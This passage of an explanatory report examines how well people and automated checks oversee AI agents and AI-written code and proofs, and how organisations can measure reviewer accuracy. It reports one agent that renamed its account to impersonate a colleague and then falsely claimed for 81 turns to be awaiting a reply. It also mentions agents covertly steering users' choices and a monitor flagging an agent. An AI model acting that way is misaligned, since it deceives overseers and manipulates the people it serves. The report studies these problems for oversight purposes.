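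Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. An automated check, which looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals give this breakdown:

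| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column shows what a person would add to the check. Testers refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the check allowed, or about 5%. Having them review every command the check allowed would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116, so the commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people too.

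Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the study. The testers were also not working on their own code, and a programmer whose own database was at risk would probably look harder. The comparison measures only sensitivity, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Data from real use also favor the automated check, though that comparison is less controlled. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model did the grading, and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

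In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes its staff as saying that almost everyone inside the company already used it. Within a very short time, the agent had taken over the typing while people approved its commands, and then software had taken over the approving. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, who then has to judge an unusual case after hours of approving nothing. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

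### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a deeper problem than too many prompts is that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is correct, safe and likely to have side effects. The evidence for that judgment is spread over plans, tool calls, reasoning and messages between components, and it arrives faster than anyone can read it, so people take shortcuts. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. People who rarely need to step in also lose track of the work and get out of practice, as Bainbridge's operators did, though those operators weren't also using the plant for a project of their own.

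The tester study supports the part of this argument about attention. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of the drop may have occurred because people who click quickly get through more prompts, so they make up more of the later responses. The study does not show a lasting loss of skill, and the evidence from colonoscopy for such a loss was mixed.

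Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action within a plan that is already running. That difference is real, but it is as much a reason to change what agents ask of people as to doubt that people can adapt.

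Several of the paper's remedies change the question the user is asked. An agent could complete a logical unit of work and show all the changes together. It could run freely within set limits and stop only before consequential steps, where it would offer alternatives instead of a single plan to accept or reject. The user could write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Other remedies are up to employers, who could enforce breaks, rotate people between assisted and unassisted work, and bar people from giving approvals that benefit them. Users may resist some of these remedies, since early evidence suggests they dislike designs that reduce overreliance.

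Claude Code's own figures give some reason to expect that people review larger decisions more carefully. Users reject 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Users often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so 39% is not an error rate. It does show that the same people who approve nearly every command will read a plan and reject it.

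### Interrupting

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they let it run without approvals more often, but they also interrupt it more. In data from late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as users switching from checking every step to watching and stepping in. It argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety.

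People lose little when they stop approving routine commands one by one, because that check caught about one planted danger in seven. It is harder to tell whether they use the attention they save to oversee agents where it matters more. When Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. On Anthropic's public programming interface, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where they presumably had more to catch.

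People also have to be watching an agent to interrupt it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. That is longer than the half hour that people can usefully watch a display where little happens. The agent can help by stopping to ask questions. On complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, although nobody measured whether it asked at the right moments.

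Early intervention helps a good deal when it happens. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The typical error entered 18% of the way through the run and did not become visible until much later. In 72% of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, which came from older systems. Because the study covered only failed runs, its percentages don't measure how often agents go wrong.

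In one example, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Anyone watching at the start could have stopped it, but someone who inspected only the result would have seen that the code was missing and might not have thought to look for a renamed account. In 56 of the 95 runs, restarting would not have helped because the fault lay in a plan or policy that the new run would have repeated, which is another reason to spend time on the plan.

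Knowing the subject seems to matter more than knowing how to program. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. When a session ran into trouble, users whom a classifier rated as experts in the task reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions, while everyone else abandoned 5 to 7%. The classifier judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude, so some of the link between expertise and outcomes comes from how expertise was measured.

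### Inspecting finished code

Software companies have traditionally relied on developers to read each other's *pull requests*, which are proposed sets of changes to the shared code, before the changes go in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

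The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes, with 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews with a written comment fell from 39% of changes to 21%, while silent approvals stayed at around half of changes. These figures imply that the number of changes no person had reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

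Yet the share of changes that were *reversions*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. If people were missing more errors, one might expect that share to rise.

But a faulty change is reverted only if someone notices the fault, traces it to that change, and decides to undo the change instead of patching it. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 changes are faulty, reviewers catch 50, and developers later notice 20 of the other 50 and undo half of those. The reversion rate is then 1%. Now suppose that reviewers catch only 30, and that developers, who know the code less well because AI wrote it, notice 21 of the remaining 70 and again undo about ten. The reversion rate is still about 1%, although 40% more faults have reached the product.

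The data from He and colleagues give other reasons for caution. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes, and the researchers could not tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones in AI-written code. Their developer-level measure attributes each reversion to the person who submits it, not to the person whose faulty change was undone. However, in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature, and AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than similar ones. The researchers conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but that slower-developing problems, such as code that is hard to maintain, remain possible. The rate would also have stayed flat if AI reviewers had fully replaced people, or if people had never caught much.

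Human review is also thinning in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed more than 2,000 AI-related software repositories. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code fell to 36% of their former rate on changes with traceable AI use and to 46% on the rest. About 80% of changes without detected AI use still got a formal human review, but reviewers commented less per line. Some of the decline may reflect cleaner code, or AI reviewers making the obvious comments first. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people with AI help closed without an explicit review, and that contributors who did not own the code got theirs approved faster than core members did. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), citing earlier research, notes that a person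 who appears in the record may be steering the agent instead of independently reviewing its code.

Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research or software and question the people responsible for it, as in a thesis defence, at short notice and without letting them use AI to answer. If nobody could explain the work, releases that depend on it would stop. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail such an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits.

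No company has tried this test yet. A pass would not prove that review works, because someone who understands the code may still have missed its faults. A failure would be more informative, since a team that cannot say what its code does cannot correct it.

### Checking a proof

Mathematics offers reviewers better conditions than software does, because a complete proof contains everything a reader needs to judge it. On 5 October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The paper refuted two assumptions, one about how fast any algorithm can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and the other about how fast any algorithm can find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof. According to Vassilevska Williams's note on the write-up, she and Alman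 simplified and strengthened it.

In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding the set of links that connects a network with the lowest total weight, in time proportional to the network's size and without random choices. The problem had been open for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

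Alman and Vassilevska Williams did a real review, because it is hard to shorten a proof without following it, and rebuilding an argument in simpler form will often expose any gap. They also changed the result, which they could not have done by merely signing off on it. But this took experts' time, and AI can produce proofs faster than experts can rebuild them.

Computers can take over the line-by-line checking. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small program confirms that each step follows by fixed rules. People then don't need to read the proof, however long it is. They still have to read the theorem's statement, because the program confirms only that the proof establishes the theorem as written.

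A small mistake in formalising a conjecture can change its meaning. The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. Suppose somebody formalises it as "for every N there are primes p and q, both greater than N, that differ by at most 2". An AI could prove this at once by letting p and q be the same prime. The computer would be right to accept the proof, but the proof would establish only Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes.

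Definitions can also be wrong. The Riemann hypothesis, proved with AI in November 2026, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Textbooks introduce that function as an infinite sum, which converges in only part of the plane, and then extend it to the rest. Lean assigns the value zero to sums that do not converge. Formalising the function as the sum alone would therefore create a vast number of false zeros, and Lean would accept a "disproof" of the hypothesis. An expert can catch such a mistake by reading a page or so of definitions and testing them on familiar cases. Few other kinds of oversight establish so much with so little reading. This is seldom possible for software, because a full statement of what a large program should do may be nearly as long as the program.

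Judging whether a result matters still takes someone who knows the field, because a proof checker can only check whether the proof is correct. Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered the exponent for the three-number problem from 2 to 1.9992. On a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the time, ignoring everything else that affects speed. The result is important because computer scientists had assumed the exponent couldn't go below 2, and their arguments that many other problems have no fast solution relied on that assumption. Even people who know the field are running short of attention. Aaronson says he had almost forgotten another AI-assisted result days after it appeared, though it would have been among the best of 2025.

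### More supervision, or less of it

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect controlling AI to take up a growing share of human work. They use "control" to include specifying what the AI should do as well as checking what it did. They compare this shift with industrialisation, when machines took over physical labour and people moved to operating and monitoring them. They also expect businesses to favour control, because a poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using.

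*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a different future, in which people lose influence without any AI having to seize power. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's labour, money and consent, and that need weakens as AI supplies more of what people used to supply. Each replacement can make sense to whoever decides on it, and an organisation that keeps slower human steps may lose out to one that drops them.

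Current usage fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of people's daily work. Claude Code's users mostly decide what to build, and the mathematicians spent their time on verification and explanation. But the changes in code review fit Kulveit and colleagues' account better. The company that He and colleagues studied set out to produce more, and human review of its code shrank as a side effect. AI can also supervise, as the automated check on commands shows. Bodkin and colleagues describe a scale of AI adoption published by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. At the highest step, Claude starts most of the agents, while people set the intent and look only at exceptions. Cherny places Anthropic one step below that.

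Narayanan and Kapoor's business argument for human review is strongest while AI often fails. At a 50% failure rate, mistakes quickly hurt a company that skips review. As the error rate falls, a reviewer saves the company less but costs the same, so it has less reason to keep one unless someone outside the company requires it. A company can then keep employing people to supervise AI long after they have stopped changing what it does, so counting supervisors will not show which forecast is right.

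## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers correct errors?

Most organisations record who signed off an output, when, how long they took and what they overrode. These records don't show which overrides were mistakes or which approved outputs contain errors that nobody has noticed yet. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reading individual cases alongside rejection rates and review times, and warns that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight. Review time is informative mainly when it is very short. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim cannot have read the file, but a longer time may only mean that the file was left open.

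Records are better at showing whether a correction came in time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The agent's run ended 2.5 hours after that. But a problem that nobody noticed leaves no such record. To measure how many errors reviewers miss, an organisation needs cases where it knows the right answer.

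### Planting known errors

A *seeded error* is a known fault placed among real cases to measure how many faults reviewers catch. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1 to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button. If the threat was planted, the system identifies it as such, and the screener examines the bag again without it. The share of planted threats that a screener catches estimates the screener's sensitivity. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score too low to retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

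*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners caught 79% of almost 1,200 such attempts, a lower rate than for the planted images. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of catching a real item. The scores are therefore useful for comparing screeners, but they overstate how many real threats get caught.

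This may be partly because screeners recognise the fakes. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images. About a third contained visible editing faults or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag. A screener could learn to look for bad editing instead of weapons. Airports can reduce the problem by replacing old images and discarding unrealistic ones, and can check the scores against smuggling tests.

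The airport's scores also left out false alarms, so a screener who suspected every bag would have scored 100%. The system's count of rejected bags could not be used to measure false alarms, because screeners reject many bags for reasons such as liquids. A good test therefore also includes cases that somebody has verified as sound.

Seeds also tend to resemble faults that people already know about. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test with only inserted mistakes would not have revealed this weakness, and human reviewers could have a similar one. An organisation can base its seeds on past incidents and successful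 appeals, and ask outsiders to design others, but it still needs to audit real cases for faults that nobody thought to plant.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes how to build a test case. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified original, makes one known change, and compares results under neutral instructions with results under an explicit instruction to audit. The procedure was designed for testing AI, but the comparison would also be useful with people. A reviewer who finds the error only when told to look for one has the skill to find it but did not use that skill under the neutral instructions.

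Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to plant flaws, such as a hidden security hole in a code change, and report the share that get past both automated monitors and people. American clinical laboratories already have to process samples whose results are known to whoever runs the test but not to the laboratory. Pistillo and colleagues work at Apollo Research, which has used planted failures to test automated monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI. But they know of no published test of the people who review what such monitors flag.

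Where a company plants its seeds determines what it tests. Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Seeds scattered across all agent activity would mostly test the monitors. To test the reviewers, the company would have to put seeds among those 50. Adding five a week would use a tenth of the reviewers' capacity and take 20 weeks to reach 100 seeds. Maguire and Dunn planned a similar test for baggage screeners who judge the alarms of an automatic explosives detector.

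### How many seeds are enough

Suppose reviewers catch 15 of 20 seeded errors. Their measured sensitivity is 75%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 51% to 91%. If their true rate were 51%, they would catch 15 or more in only about one in 40 such tests, and they would catch 15 or fewer about as rarely if it were 91%. The test therefore can't distinguish reviewers who miss about half of all errors from reviewers who miss about a tenth. If they caught 150 of 200, the interval would narrow to about 68% to 81%.

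Measuring the false-alarm rate takes even more cases. If the machine errs in 2% of cases and reviewers fix 75% of its errors, they remove more errors than they add only if they wrongly change less than about 1.5% of its correct outputs. Reviewers who raise no false alarms on 100 correct outputs could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. They would have to review about 240 correct outputs without a false alarm to rule out a rate above 1.5%.

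Scores for individuals also need a lot of data. Buser and colleagues calculated that each screener would have to see 93 planted images in the first six months before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners instead of chance. The number was 189 in the last six months, when most screeners scored so high that the test could hardly separate them. The researchers recommend at least 80% when a score has consequences for the person. In the last six months that required 324 images, and 82% of screeners had not seen that many.

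Rare, severe errors are the hardest to test. If one occurs in every 10,000 cases, an organisation would have to recheck about 200,000 random cases to find 20. It can plant such errors instead, but it has to count them separately, because a good average can hide a weakness in the most dangerous category. If only two of 20 planted errors are severe and reviewers catch both, they could still be catching as few as 16% of severe errors overall. To be 95% confident that reviewers catch at least 95% of severe errors, the organisation would need to see them catch 59 out of 59.

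### Lack of skill or deference to the machine

A low score does not show why reviewers missed the errors. To find out, an organisation can have them judge some cases independently and others after seeing the machine's answer. Nobody should judge the same case twice, and the cases in each condition should vary between reviewers so that neither condition gets all the hard ones. Dratsch's mammogram experiment tested deference by planting wrong suggestions. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were always right, to establish the supposed AI's credibility. An organisation that copies this design should add cases with no suggestion, to see how the same people answer alone.

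Gan and Gan, whose model links better automated checks to weaker human skill, propose measuring people and the check on the same scale:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of errors caught, and z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.645. Reviewers who catch half the errors and raise false alarms on 5% of sound cases have a d′ of 1.645. If people and the check contribute independent evidence and people use it all, the squares add up:

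d′² together = d′² of people alone + d′² of the check alone

The organisation tests people with the check, people without it, and the check alone. The table shows this comparison for three teams, each with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The skilled team's results come from Gan and Gan's example, and the other two teams' results are hypothetical.

| Team | Check alone catches | People alone catch | Together they catch | Shortfall in d′² |
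|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, uses the check well | 80.4% | 50.0% | 91.1% | None |
| Unskilled | 80.4% | 21.5% | 84.1% | None |
| Skilled, adopts the check's answers | 80.4% | 50.0% | 80.4% | 2.7 |

Only the unskilled team needs training. The team that adopts the check's answers already has the skill but loses the benefit of it by deferring. An organisation that tested people only with the check switched on would see similar scores for the two teams, 84.1% and 80.4%, and might train the wrong one.

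A shortfall can have causes other than deference. Reviewers and the check may detect the same errors, or the check may report only pass or fail when a graded score would be more informative. To isolate deference, an organisation can collect errors that the check wrongly passes and show them to reviewers both with the check switched off and with its wrong answer displayed. In the eye-tracking experiment, which used this method, radiologists working without the AI found most of the cancers it missed. Their lower detection rate when they saw its output therefore probably came from deferring to it or relying on it to show them where to look.

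An organisation also has to notice when the check itself stops working well, which can happen while it still returns answers. Gan and Gan suggest retesting the check on its own with new cases from current work. A fall in its d′ would show, for example, that the work had moved into areas the check does not cover.

These tests can overstate unaided skill, since people who know the machine is off may concentrate harder. The tests are also imprecise. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of the skilled team's d′ is about 0.25, so its unaided detection rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 68%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the sound cases, so using 400 of them cuts the standard error to 0.16.

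### Checking approvals as well as overrides

Seeded errors and reading tests use prepared cases. To check real ones, an organisation can randomly sample past approvals and overrides and have an independent expert decide each case again without seeing the earlier answers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record the kind of human review an output received, its defects and their severity, and whether the defects were found during review, before use or afterwards. The ICO expects organisations to document the sample size and the error rate they will tolerate when people test a system.

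Suppose reviewers overrode 300 of 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and approved the other 9,700. An auditor rechecks 200 of each and finds that 120 of the sampled overrides were right and 4 of the sampled approvals were wrong. These rates imply that, across all 10,000 decisions, the reviewers fixed about 180 errors, introduced 120 and missed 194. They caught about 48% of the machine's errors and reduced the total number of errors by about 60. Auditing only the overrides would have shown that about 60% were right, but not how many errors the reviewers missed.

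The estimate of missed errors is weak because it depends on four cases. Its 95% interval runs from about 53 to 489, so the reviewers may have caught anything from 27% to 77% of the machine's errors. The estimate also roughly doubles if the auditor wrongly faults 2% of sound approvals, so a second expert should recheck every approval that the auditor faults.

### Removing or moving the reviewer

An organisation can also randomly choose which cases a person reviews, then compare the final results. This estimates net correction directly and captures effects that the other tests miss, such as staff taking less care because they expect a reviewer to catch their mistakes. Where leaving cases unreviewed would be dangerous, people can review them all in parallel, as in AITIC.

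A trial needs fewer cases if reviewers make a larger difference. Suppose the machine errs in 2% of cases. Reviewers who fix half of its errors and spoil 0.1% of its correct outputs reduce the error rate to about 1.1%, and a trial with about 3,000 cases in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they spoil 1% instead, the error rate falls to 1.98%, and the trial would need more than 7 million cases in each group. Few organisations could run a trial that large, but a smaller trial could still show that the benefit is not large.

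Moving the human step is often easier to justify than removing it. For example, an organisation could require reviewers to record their own answer before seeing the machine's in a random half of cases. To test how a new automated check affects reviewers, Gan and Gan propose introducing it to teams in random order and repeatedly testing how well people detect errors without it. Comparing teams that have the check with teams still waiting for it would separate its effects from those of changes that affect everyone, such as a harder workload.

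A short trial will miss a decline in reviewers' skills that takes years. It may also understate the value of a reviewer who is there for emergencies, because none may happen during the trial. Simulated emergencies test that role better.

### When there is no settled right answer

Nobody can count corrections when experts disagree about what is correct, as they may about which research project to fund. An organisation can still test whether reviewers make the decision themselves. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents were covertly assigned an option to favour, and the people chose that option 86% of the time. If an organisation assigns the favoured option at random from two, people who ignore the agent will choose it about half the time, whichever option is better, so any excess over half measures the agent's influence. The ICO's "mystery shopping" could also show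 whether reviewers who disagree with the AI abandon a sound objection under pressure.

Reviewers in these fields also check some things that have right answers. A funding proposal might contain a budget that does not add up, or cite a result that its source contradicts. An organisation can plant such flaws to test whether reviewers read proposals closely, but this does not test whether they fund the right projects. To test that, it can have several experts independently judge a sample of proposals. If nearly all of them reject a proposal that the reviewers approved on the AI's advice, the approval was probably a mistake.
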